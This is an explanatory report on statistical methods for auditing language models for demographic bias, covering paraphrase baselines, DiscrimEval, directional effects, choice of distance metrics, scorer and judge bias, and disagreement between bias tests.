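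A permutation test doesn't assume that the scores follow a particular distribution. The tester pools the responses to both prompts, shuffles them into two new sets, measures the distance between the sets and repeats this many times. If few shuffled pairs of sets are as far apart as the original pair, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* applies this procedure to the similarity in meaning between responses. The shuffling needs no extra responses from the model, which are usually the main expense. A non-significant result means only that the test found no shift in the chosen measure.

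### Changing the group also changes the wording

A gap can be too large to be due to chance and still have little to do with the group. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) took 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender was clinically irrelevant and swapped the words that indicate it. A small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions. It also changed 14.1% of its answers when the researchers left the gender alone and reworded one sentence of each question. The difference is about 7 questions, which could easily be due to chance, so the 14.9% figure is not good evidence of gender bias in diagnosis.

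They describe the problem as a compound treatment, one that bundles the factor of interest with something else. A tester can change a patient's gender in a prompt only by changing the text, such as a pronoun, a name, or a line that states the gender. Speaking of "the effect of gender" assumes that all these versions have the same effect. If the model also reacts to the particular words, the measured change combines that reaction with the effect of gender.

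This point is narrower than the philosophical objection to swapping groups. It doesn't depend on any view of what gender is, and it would also apply to a test that changed a patient's home town. It isn't limited to unusual phrases such as "White cartoonist", since even a natural swap changes the words.

### Paraphrases as a control

Yang and colleagues therefore compare each swap with a paraphrase baseline, much as a drug trial compares a drug with a placebo. For every prompt, they measure the fraction of tokens the swap changes and ask GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changes nearly the same fraction. In a 58-token message about arm pain, swapping the gender changes one token, and the matching paraphrase also changes one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly".

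The matching matters because larger edits have larger effects, so almost any gender swap would look harmless compared with a heavy paraphrase. When paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens in a set of patient descriptions, a small Llama model changed 6% of its answers about whether the patient could manage at home. When paraphrases changed 60% of the tokens, the model changed 14% of its answers.

The main test then works prompt by prompt. Let p be the original prompt, p′ the version with the group swapped and p″ the paraphrase. Let d be the difference between the model's answer probabilities for two prompts. For each prompt, the tester calculates

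Δ = d(p, p′) − d(p, p″)

and tests whether the average of Δ is above zero. If a swap moves the probabilities by 0.05 and the paraphrase by 0.04, Δ is 0.01. Pairing the two edits of the same prompt prevents unusually sensitive prompts from distorting the comparison.

Yang and colleagues use either the Jensen-Shannon divergence or the related Kullback-Leibler divergence as the measure d. They also count changed answers and calculate two measures of how consistently a model answers the original and edited prompts.

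### Medical decisions

They applied the method to MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions whose creators had reported that gender and writing style influenced language models more than they did human experts. Two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, answered three yes-or-no questions about each patient: whether to manage at home, whether to visit a clinic, and whether to use resources such as laboratory tests. The edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added hedges such as "maybe", or added expressive language such as exclamations.

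Four edits, three questions, two models and five measures make 120 tests. After a correction for the number of tests, only five showed a larger effect than the paraphrase did. All five concerned expressive language in the smaller model, and none concerned gender.

The researchers would have reached a different conclusion if they had controlled only for sampling noise. They used a permutation test to compare ten answers to each original prompt with ten answers to its edited version, and 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model differed by more than chance. Twelve of those 14, including two for gender swaps in the larger model, did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. The two analyses used different statistics, so the baseline may not be the only reason their results differ, but the comparison suggests that a permutation test alone cannot show sensitivity to a group.

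A method that detects so little could be too weak to detect anything. To check, Yang and colleagues swapped each patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model changed its answer for 87% of patients and the larger one for 96%, far more than after paraphrasing. They also checked for false positives by making each patient one year older and asking the same question. Nearly all the measures correctly showed no effect.

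These checks show that the method detects a very large effect and seldom reports one where none should exist, but not that it can detect a modest bias with 100 patients. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their medical datasets are small. They also note that a paraphrase may slightly change the meaning of a medical description, which inflates the baseline and makes real effects harder to find.

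Another limitation is that Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and stronger models may react less to wording. On the 919 exam questions, a 70-billion-parameter model changed 6.0% of its answers after a paraphrase, less than half the smaller model's rate. It changed 7.4% after a gender swap, and this time the difference between the two rates was statistically significant. A paraphrase alone would have produced about four fifths as many changes as the gender swap, but the rest probably reflect gender. If wording matters less in newer models, any remaining sensitivity to groups should be easier to detect.

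### DiscrimEval with and without the control

The same question arises for DiscrimEval, one of the forced-choice tests in the Meta study. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues developed it at Anthropic and described it in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). The test covers 70 decisions, from approving a loan to granting parole, and "yes" always benefits the person. Combining each decision with nine ages, three genders and five racial groups produces 9,450 prompts.

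For each prompt, the researchers recorded the probability of "yes" and converted it to log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). A group's discrimination score is the average difference between its log-odds and those for a 60-year-old white man. If the probability of "yes" is 50% for him, a score of +1 means it is 73% for the other group.

Anthropic's Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and all the non-white groups over white men, and disfavoured people over 60. Racial effects were smaller when names indicated race, and the difference for Black names was not statistically significant.

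Yang and colleagues repeated the test with the two Llama models and 14 comparisons, two for gender, four for race and eight for age. The raw effects in the larger model were similar to those in Claude 2.0, at +1.00 for Black applicants, +0.70 for non-binary applicants and −0.72 for 100-year-olds. But none of the 14 comparisons significantly exceeded the paraphrase baseline in either model.

This result weakens the case for reading a raw DiscrimEval gap as a response to race or age. It does not overturn the finding for Claude 2.0, a model Yang and colleagues did not test. Each comparison used only 70 scenarios, and the tests did not account for the direction of the change.

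### When size hides direction

A paraphrase and a group swap can change a model's decisions by the same amount and have very different consequences. Suppose a lender's model gives four applicants these changes in their chance of approval, in percentage points:

| Applicant | After a paraphrase | After changing "man" to "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| First | +5 | −5 |
| Second | −5 | −5 |
| Third | +5 | −5 |
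| Fourth | −5 | −5 |
| Average size of change | 5 | 5 |
| Average change | 0 | −5 |

A test that compares only the size of the gaps finds no difference between the two edits. But over 10,000 applications, the paraphrases would leave the number of approvals about the same, while the swap would leave women with 500 fewer loans. A gap no larger than paraphrase noise can therefore be unfair if it is always in the same direction. The matching criterion also misses this, because the Wasserstein-1 distance has no sign.

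The average change is also easier to separate from noise. If paraphrases move each decision by 5 points in a random direction, the average change over 100 applications will typically be within about half a point of zero, while the swap's average would still be −5 points.

The DiscrimEval effects of up to one log-odds unit are averages of this kind, so they could reflect a consistent preference even though they are no larger than the changes from paraphrasing. Tamkin and colleagues have some evidence for this in Claude 2.0. They rewrote the prompts in six other styles, such as an emotional plea, a formal list and a version full of typing errors. The gaps were larger in emotional prompts and smaller in formal lists, but their overall direction stayed the same. Black applicants also did better than white applicants in almost all decisions.

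The variation in gap size still supports Yang and colleagues' warning. Tamkin and colleagues reduced the gaps by adding instructions, such as a statement that discrimination is illegal. But the scores varied about as much between writing styles as between these instructions, so a single raw score is weak evidence of how strongly a model favours a group.

Paraphrases can also shift answers consistently in one direction, so a consistent direction is not conclusive either. Yang and colleagues repeated an earlier study of pain treatment in which GPT-2 Large decided whether to give medication to patients of different races and genders. Five of 28 comparisons between groups showed a significant difference in the average probability of refusal. But paraphrasing alone shifted that average significantly in 18 of 28 comparisons, including four of those five. A fair test of direction therefore has to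 compare the average effect of swapping groups with that of paraphrasing.

### Professors, nurses and changes that answers miss

Yang and colleagues found a clear directional bias when they used such a test. They gave Alibaba's Qwen3 models 4,472 short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. They then swapped the gender in both directions and fitted the equation

Δ = β · s + error

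where Δ is the log-odds of "professor" after the swap minus the log-odds after a paraphrase, and s is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. If swaps to female lowered the log-odds by 0.6 and swaps to male raised them by 0.4, β would be −0.5. Any shift common to both kinds of swap cancels out.

The estimate was about −0.5 for both the 8- and the 32-billion-parameter models and was very unlikely to be due to chance. If a man had a 50% chance of being classified as a professor, a woman with the same biography would have about a 38% chance. But few answers changed, because the models were nearly certain about most biographies. In the larger model, the share of answers that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher for the swap than for the paraphrase.

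An auditor who counted changed answers might therefore have called the model unbiased. In a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller model's excess of changed answers was not statistically significant, but the tests based on probabilities still detected the bias easily. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, "yes" is still the most likely answer, but a user who samples responses will see it less often.

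This supports the form of the matching criterion, which compares distributions instead of single answers. If "yes" scores 1 and "no" scores 0, the fall from 95% to 85% is a Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.10. But Yang and colleagues read the probabilities directly from the models, which is impossible for closed models such as Claude and has no simple equivalent for long responses. If a tester had to estimate the distance from 50 sampled answers per prompt, chance alone would produce distances of about 0.05 at these probabilities.

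Huang and colleagues sampled enough text to avoid that problem, but they did not compare their swaps with paraphrases. Part of the 0.13 gap between the baker and the accountant could come from changing any word in so short a prompt. A tester could check this by replacing "friend" with "buddy" and measuring how much the sentiment changes.

### Could paraphrases set the tolerance?

A paraphrase baseline could set ε, the largest distance the criterion allows, whose value Huang and colleagues left open. The tester would require the distance after a group swap to be no greater than the distance after a paraphrase of the same length. This rule would adjust to the scale of each sentiment classifier, and a model would not fail merely because it reacts to every change of wording.

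The rule would also reward unstable models, so a developer could pass the test by making a model less stable. The two models that answered the medical exam questions changed 14.1% and 6.0% of their answers after a paraphrase. If a gender swap changed 10% of the answers in each, only the less stable model would pass, although patients would face the same gap.

The paraphrase baseline is more useful as a guide to what a test can attribute to the group. A distance below it is weak evidence of sensitivity to the group, while one clearly above it needs an explanation. The acceptable distance depends on the possible harm. A lender should worry about a consistent 5-point loss for women even if paraphrases move individual decisions just as far. A tester could set one limit for the distance based on that harm, and a stricter one for the average change in either direction, after subtracting the average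 effect of the paraphrases. The first limit would still be needed, because opposite gaps on different prompts would cancel out in the average.

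## Does the criterion carry over from sentiment to other measures?

A model that writes equally cheerful text about women and men could still refuse women's requests more often or give them worse advice. A tester can check for these differences by replacing sentiment with another measure, and Huang and colleagues designed their method to allow this. The formula is fairly easy to reuse, but it is harder to say what a good result on one measure implies about the others, or whether a gap of 0.1 is equally serious on all of them.

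### Measures and suitable distances

The Wasserstein-1 distance needs scores on a scale because it depends on how far each score has to move. Some measures sort responses into categories with no natural order, and others compare two responses instead of scoring one. These need a different distance:

| Measure | What the tester compares | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, regard | Scores under each prompt | Wasserstein-1 distance |
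| Toxicity | Scores, or shares of toxic responses | Wasserstein-1 distance, with both shares reported |
| Yes-or-no decisions, refusals | Probability of "yes" or of a refusal | Difference in probability |
| Unordered categories, such as careers | Share of each category | Total variation distance |
| Text similarity | Pairs of responses | Similarity across prompts against similarity within a prompt |
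| Stereotype rating by a judge model | Pairs of responses, one per group | Rate of stereotypes minus rate of reversed stereotypes |
| Certified bias | Sets of responses, one per group | Probability that a detector finds no bias |

Regard, which Sheng and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures how favourably a text portrays the person or group it describes. The sentence "He was delighted to have got away with the robbery" sounds cheerful but portrays the man badly. If a classifier labels regard as negative, neutral or positive, the tester can score the labels 0, 0.5 and 1 and compute the distance as before. This assumes that neutral is exactly halfway between the other two.

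LangFair, a software library from CVS Health, offers two versions of the sentiment test. Strict parity measures the Wasserstein-1 distance between the distributions of sentiment scores. Weak parity compares the shares of responses that score above a single cut-off (0.5 by default), so it can miss differences between scores on the same side of the cut-off.

For toxicity, Bouchard reports the share of responses that a classifier scores at 0.5 or above. On 1,000 unfinished sentences chosen because they tend to draw toxic text, this share ranged from 18.1% for GPT-4o to 64.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. On the pairs of the form "The man should work as..." and "The woman should work as...", it was 0.000 for all five models. Toxicity this rare barely affects the distance between groups. If 0.2% of responses about one group are toxic and 0.1% about another, the shares differ by only 0.1 percentage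 points, even though toxic responses are twice as common for the first group.

A ratio would show the doubling, but Czarnowska and colleagues warn that ratios can exaggerate tiny differences when both rates are low and are hard to interpret without the original figures. Reporting both rates avoids these problems.

### Decisions and unordered categories

For yes-or-no answers, the Wasserstein-1 distance is the difference between the two probabilities of "yes". Yang and colleagues also use the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

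KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) ln(P(k)/Q(k))

where P(k) and Q(k) are the probabilities of answer k under the two prompts. This gives more weight to changes near certainty. A fall in "yes" from 95% to 85% has a divergence of 0.051, while a fall from 55% to 45% has one of 0.020. The Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.10 in both cases. If "no" means losing a loan, the larger figure for the first case has some appeal, because the applicant's risk has tripled from 5% to 15%. But ten in every hundred applicants lose a loan in either case, which is a good reason to count them equally.

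Another measure in use, mutual information, captures how well a model's answer to one prompt predicts its answer to the other. A high value is supposed to show that the model is consistent. Suppose a lender's model approves half of a set of applicants when the prompts describe them as men, and reverses every decision when the prompts describe them as women. The mutual information is 0.69, the same as if no decision had changed, because each answer still perfectly predicts the other. The phi coefficient, a correlation for pairs of yes-or-no answers, distinguishes the two cases because it is −1 when every decision reverses and 1 when none does.

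Careers, films and diagnoses have no natural order. A tester could score "nurse" as 0, "surgeon" as 0.5 and "engineer" as 1, but the Wasserstein-1 distance would depend on these arbitrary numbers. If a model always recommended nursing to women and surgery to men, the distance would be 0.5. Swapping the scores for surgeon and engineer would raise it to 1.

The total variation distance avoids this. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. If a model recommends the three careers to women 60%, 20% and 20% of the time, and to men 20%, 60% and 20% of the time, the distance is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.4. The Wasserstein-1 distance gives the same answer if the distance between any two different categories is set to 1.

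### Comparing responses in pairs

Text similarity measures score pairs of responses rather than individual ones. LangFair's version of ROUGE-L, a common measure of shared wording, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both responses and divides its length by that of the responses. "Then he drove his car to work" and "Then she drove her car to work" share five of seven words, so their similarity is 0.71. Bouchard recommends masking the pronouns first, which raises the similarity to 1. Cosine similarity instead compares lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning.

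A low similarity can simply mean that a prompt allows many answers. The five models' average cosine similarity between paired responses was about 0.9 for summaries of a conversation, whose content the conversation largely fixes. For the open-ended pairs about men's and women's work, it was between 0.51 and 0.57. Bouchard takes these low values as a sign that the models respond systematically differently to the two genders. That doesn't follow without a comparison with two responses to the same prompt, which could also recommend different jobs. Let s(x, x′) be the average similarity between responses to the two prompts, and s(x, x) and s(x′, x′) the average similarity between separate responses to each one. A fairer measure of the gap is

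½[s(x, x) + s(x′, x′)] − s(x, x′)

which is zero when the two prompts have the same output distribution. If the similarity across prompts is 0.57 and the similarity within each is 0.58, the gap is only 0.01. If the similarity within each is 0.80, the gap is 0.23.

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) built a similar correction into a test of stereotypes. Using OpenAI's models and real requests from ChatGPT users, they varied only the name that the chatbot had stored for the user. They then gave GPT-4o a request and two responses, without indicating which name had produced which, and asked it whether giving one response to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype.

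Their example of the role of chance is a request for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Let p be the probability that a woman gets an education answer and q the probability that a man does. Suppose the judge considers it a harmful stereotype when a woman gets education and a man gets engineering. This happens with probability p(1 − q), and the reverse happens with probability q(1 − p). Eloundou and colleagues subtract the second rate from the first:

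p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q

If both names get each answer half the time, a quarter of the pairs look stereotypical and another quarter look like the reverse, so the rating is zero. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.4, the rating is 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.2. In this simple case, the rating is the Wasserstein-1 distance for "gave an education answer" with a sign added. It therefore still compares distributions, but the sign also shows the direction of the difference, which the original criterion does not. When ratings are averaged across prompts, however, stereotypes on some prompts can cancel reversed stereotypes on others. Eloundou and colleagues rarely found prompts with a negative rating.

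Across random English requests, the rating was below 0.1% for all six models. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other models averaged below 1% on every task. With GPT-4o mini, ratings were about twice as high when the name came from the chatbot's memory of earlier chats as when it came from the user's written instructions.

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, use a statistical guarantee instead of a distance. The tester specifies a large population of prompts, draws sets that differ only in the group term, gets one response to each prompt, and runs a bias detector on the responses. The method then calculates a range that, with high confidence, contains the probability that the detector would find no bias in a new set. If the detector finds no bias in any of 50 sets, the lower end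 of a 95% range is 0.025^(1/50), or 93%. With 1,000 sets, it rises to 99.6%.

Unlike a benchmark average, this guarantee covers untested prompts from the same population. It is only as meaningful as the bias detector, which Chaudhary and colleagues leave to the user because different fields have different notions of bias. The detector also has to allow for chance differences between responses. If it flagged every pair in which one person got education projects and the other engineering projects, a model that gave everyone each kind half the time would pass only 50% of the time.

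### What a pass on one measure guarantees

There is one condition under which a model passes on every measure at once. Let P and Q be the probabilities of complete texts under the two prompts. For whole texts, the total variation distance δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of texts:

δ = max over E of |P(E) − Q(E)|

Now take any measure with scores from 0 to 1.

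1. Choose a cut-off τ. The texts that score above τ form a set, so the probabilities of scoring above τ differ by at most δ.
2. This is true of every cut-off, so the average difference over all cut-offs is also at most δ.
3. That average is the Wasserstein-1 distance, as Jiang and colleagues proved, so the distance is at most δ.

If δ is zero, the two prompts' scores have the same distribution on every measure. No bound smaller than δ holds for every measure, because a measure that scores 1 for texts that are more likely under the first prompt and 0 for the rest has a distance of exactly δ between its two score distributions.

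The bound is of little practical use because harmless differences can make δ large. If every response to a woman contains "she" and no response to a man does, δ is 1, and the bound shows only that no distance exceeds 1. Masking the pronouns helps, but δ is still very hard to estimate. A thousand long responses to each prompt will probably include no two identical texts, so comparing their frequencies would give a distance of 1 even for a model whose responses don't depend on the group. A general guarantee therefore requires a very strict condition, that the model's distributions over whole texts match.

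Matching on one measure guarantees little about the others. Suppose a model's career advice always scores 0.8 for sentiment, but it recommends nursing to every woman and surgery to every man. The distance between the sentiment distributions for women and men is 0. If the measure instead scores 1 for recommending surgery and 0 otherwise, the distance is 1. A match on sentiment guarantees a match only on quantities that depend on the sentiment score alone, such as the share of responses scoring above 0.5.

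Testing more measures separately does not fully solve the problem either. Consider a model that gives these responses:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Half of responses | Warm, recommending nursing | Warm, recommending surgery |
| Other half | Cool, recommending surgery | Cool, recommending nursing |

Suppose half of a model's responses to women and half of its responses to men are warm, and that for each group half the responses discuss nursing and half discuss surgery. The model meets the criterion for sentiment and for career when each is measured separately, even if it encourages women only towards nursing and men only towards surgery. To detect this, the tester has to treat the four combinations of tone and career as categories and compare their shares between the two groups.

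A real model can also do well on one measure and badly on another. On the open-ended pairs in Bouchard's experiments, GPT-4o had the smallest sentiment gap of the five models, at 0.000, but the largest share of responses that a classifier labeled stereotypical, at 7.7%. This shows that equal sentiment can coexist with stereotypes, although the share combines responses about both genders and so does not directly measure unequal treatment.

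### What a gap means on each measure

Negative text is not necessarily harmful. Suppose two users tell a chatbot that they have lost their jobs. One gets "I'm so sorry, that must be painful and frightening", and the other gets "What a great chance for a fresh start!" The second reply will probably score higher for sentiment, but many people would prefer the first. If women usually got the sympathetic reply and men the cheerful one, there would be a sentiment gap, but it would be unclear who was worse off. Positive text can also be harmful, as with the flattering stereotype that women are wonderfully gentle carers.

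The example in the CVS Health guide shows that a larger sentiment gap can matter less than a smaller one. The largest difference between the Asian and Hispanic versions of a prompt, 0.655, came from the responses "media limited?" and "media accurate?" In another pair, the model said it could not help with the Asian version but completed the Hispanic one, and the difference was only 0.268. Either difference could be due to random sampling, but if the model consistently refused one group's prompts, that would matter far more than its choice between two adjectives.

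A gap in refusals is easier to call unfair because almost everyone who makes a legitimate request wants an answer. So is a gap in accuracy, which means that one group gets more wrong answers. But to measure accuracy, the tester must know the right answers, and the kind of error still matters. Bouchard advises comparing missed cases when a decision offers help, and false alarms when it imposes a penalty. These errors harm the person concerned, as when a model overlooks a patient's disease or wrongly reports an innocent person for a crime.

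Czarnowska and colleagues found that the choice of metric can determine whether a test detects any bias. They tested a sentiment classifier on sentences about different gender groups. For people described as "cis" (whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth), a metric based on positive sentences that the classifier failed to label positive showed a prominent gap, while one based on negative sentences wrongly labelled positive showed none.

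A tolerance chosen for sentiment should not automatically carry over to other measures. For sentiment, a distance of 0.05 might mean that every reply to one group is very slightly less positive. For refusals, it means that five more people in every hundred get no answer. For a measure that scores abusive replies as 1 and all others as 0, it means five more abusive replies in every hundred.

### Bias in the scorer

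A gap can also come from the program that scores the responses. If a language model wrote only "Some people are gay" for one group and "Some people are straight" for the other, its responses would be harmless, but scoring them with the abusive-comment classifier that Garg and colleagues studied would give a distance of 0.96. Bouchard notes that toxicity classifiers often raise false alarms about text that mentions minority groups, and counterfactual tests produce this kind of text.

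Scorer bias can also hide a difference. If a model's texts about one group should score 0.2 lower than its texts about another, but the classifier adds 0.2 whenever the first group's name appears, the measured distance will be zero.

One way to check the scorer is to swap the group words in finished responses and score them again. Nothing else in the text changes, so any change in score comes from the scorer. Demir and colleagues used such swaps to compare all scores under one prompt at a time, and a tester could also rewrite every response to mention the same group before measuring the distance. Swapping works only where it leaves the meaning intact.

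This risk is partly why Huang and colleagues added a count of opinion words to their two trained classifiers. Names and countries cannot affect the count, but it is crude. It gives "The meal was not good" the top score of 1 because the sentence has one positive word and no negative ones.

Another reason to use more than one classifier was that Huang and colleagues had used the Google service to label the data for their sentiment penalty. A model might therefore have improved its results on Google's classifier without producing more equal text. The other two classifiers also showed improvement, which makes this explanation less likely. The correlation between the classifiers' scores and human ratings is weaker evidence against scorer bias, because a classifier can rank sentences much as people do and still score every sentence about one country slightly too low.

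Judge models can detect more than a sentiment classifier can, but they have their own biases. Eloundou and colleagues initially told GPT-4o which group had received each response, and it called nearly any difference a harmful stereotype. It often gave the same verdict after they swapped the group labels, which is contradictory. Hiding the groups reduced the problem.

They then compared the judge's ratings with the average ratings of crowdworkers. The correlation was 0.86 for gender, 0.75 for Asian versus white names, 0.67 for Black versus white names, and 0.34 for Hispanic versus white names. The gender results are therefore much more trustworthy than the results for Hispanic names. Judges from other companies were not generally better, although the largest Llama 3.1 model reached 0.69 on the Hispanic comparison. These correlations come from samples of about 50 pairs, so they are fairly rough.

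Different graders can also produce different results from the same responses. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), graders found bias in 26% of answers to counterfactual questions about the care of seriously ill patients, but the rate differed between graders by more than chance would explain. A tester who relies on one grader, whether a person or a program, cannot tell how much of a result depends on the choice of grader.

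### Do different tests rank models in the same way?

Even before current language models, researchers had reason to doubt that tests of bias usually agree about which models are fairest. Such agreement would let a developer run an inexpensive test and trust the result. In 2021, Czarnowska and colleagues showed that 22 existing metrics were variations on three general forms but could still give very different results for the same model. The most important difference was what each metric counted, but some differences were artifacts of calculation. Two influential metrics added up the gaps for all groups without dividing by the number of groups. If each group differs from the overall rate by 0.02, such a metric gives 0.20 for ten groups and 0.04 for two.

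They recommend choosing metrics according to the harm at stake, and combining at least one based on a model's final answers with one based on its probabilities. Yang and colleagues' results support using both kinds, because the gender bias they found with professors and nurses was much clearer in the probabilities than in the answers.

Bouchard's results allow a newer comparison. The five GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 models can be ranked by their sentiment gap and by the cosine similarity of their paired responses. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order from fairest to least fair, and −1 would mean the opposite order. The published scores give these correlations:

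| Prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic text | −0.2 |
| Unfinished sentences with little toxicity | −0.2 |
| Conversations to summarise | −0.1 |
| Stereotypes to agree or disagree with | 0.9 |
| Open-ended pairs about men's and women's work | 0.97 |

Five models are too few for a precise estimate, and some of the ranks depend on tiny differences. Still, two unrelated rankings of five models would have a correlation of 0.9 or more only about one time in 24, so two such results out of five are unlikely to be luck. The measures seem to agree on some kinds of prompt and not on others. Agreement on stereotype questions makes sense, because an answer that changes from "agree" to "disagree" will probably change in both tone and meaning.

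Even measures of the same thing can rank models differently. On the open-ended pairs, a classifier labeled 2.5% of GPT-4o mini's responses as stereotypical, the lowest share of the five models. But GPT-4o mini had the highest, and therefore worst, scores on two measures of how unevenly stereotyped words occur alongside words for each gender.

Lum and colleagues, whose short tests failed to predict bias in realistic writing, compared like with like by using the same formulas for both. For each of 40 occupations, let m be the probability that the model writes about a man and w the probability that it writes about a woman. They calculated

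neutrality = average of |m − w|

skew = average of (m − w)

and a third score for how often the gender matched the stereotype of the occupation. If a model made every engineer a man and every nurse a woman, with equal numbers of such occupations, its skew would be 0 but its neutrality score would be 1, the worst possible.

For the short tests, Lum and colleagues either took m and w from the model's next-word probabilities, for example after "accountant is", or asked the model who a pronoun referred to. For the realistic tasks (bedtime stories, user descriptions and English exercises), they counted the pronouns in the finished texts. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three short tests, but in only two of nine comparisons on the realistic tasks. Choosing a size at random would pick the least biased one in three of the nine on average.

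Nine related comparisons of three models cannot prove that short tests are useless, although four Google models showed a similar pattern. Sampling noise may also explain some of the disagreement. Lum and colleagues generated only 30 texts per occupation with the Llama models, so even a perfectly balanced model would have a neutrality score of about 0.15. This noise raises the scores of all three Llama models by similar amounts, however, so it is unlikely to explain why the rankings changed so much. The forced-choice tests in the Meta study also poorly predicted results in free text.

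Results also varied between the realistic tasks. The middle Llama model had the best neutrality score on the English exercises but not on the stories or the user descriptions. A company that sells a bedtime-story app would therefore learn more from testing a few hundred bedtime stories than from a general bias score or a score on another kind of realistic writing.
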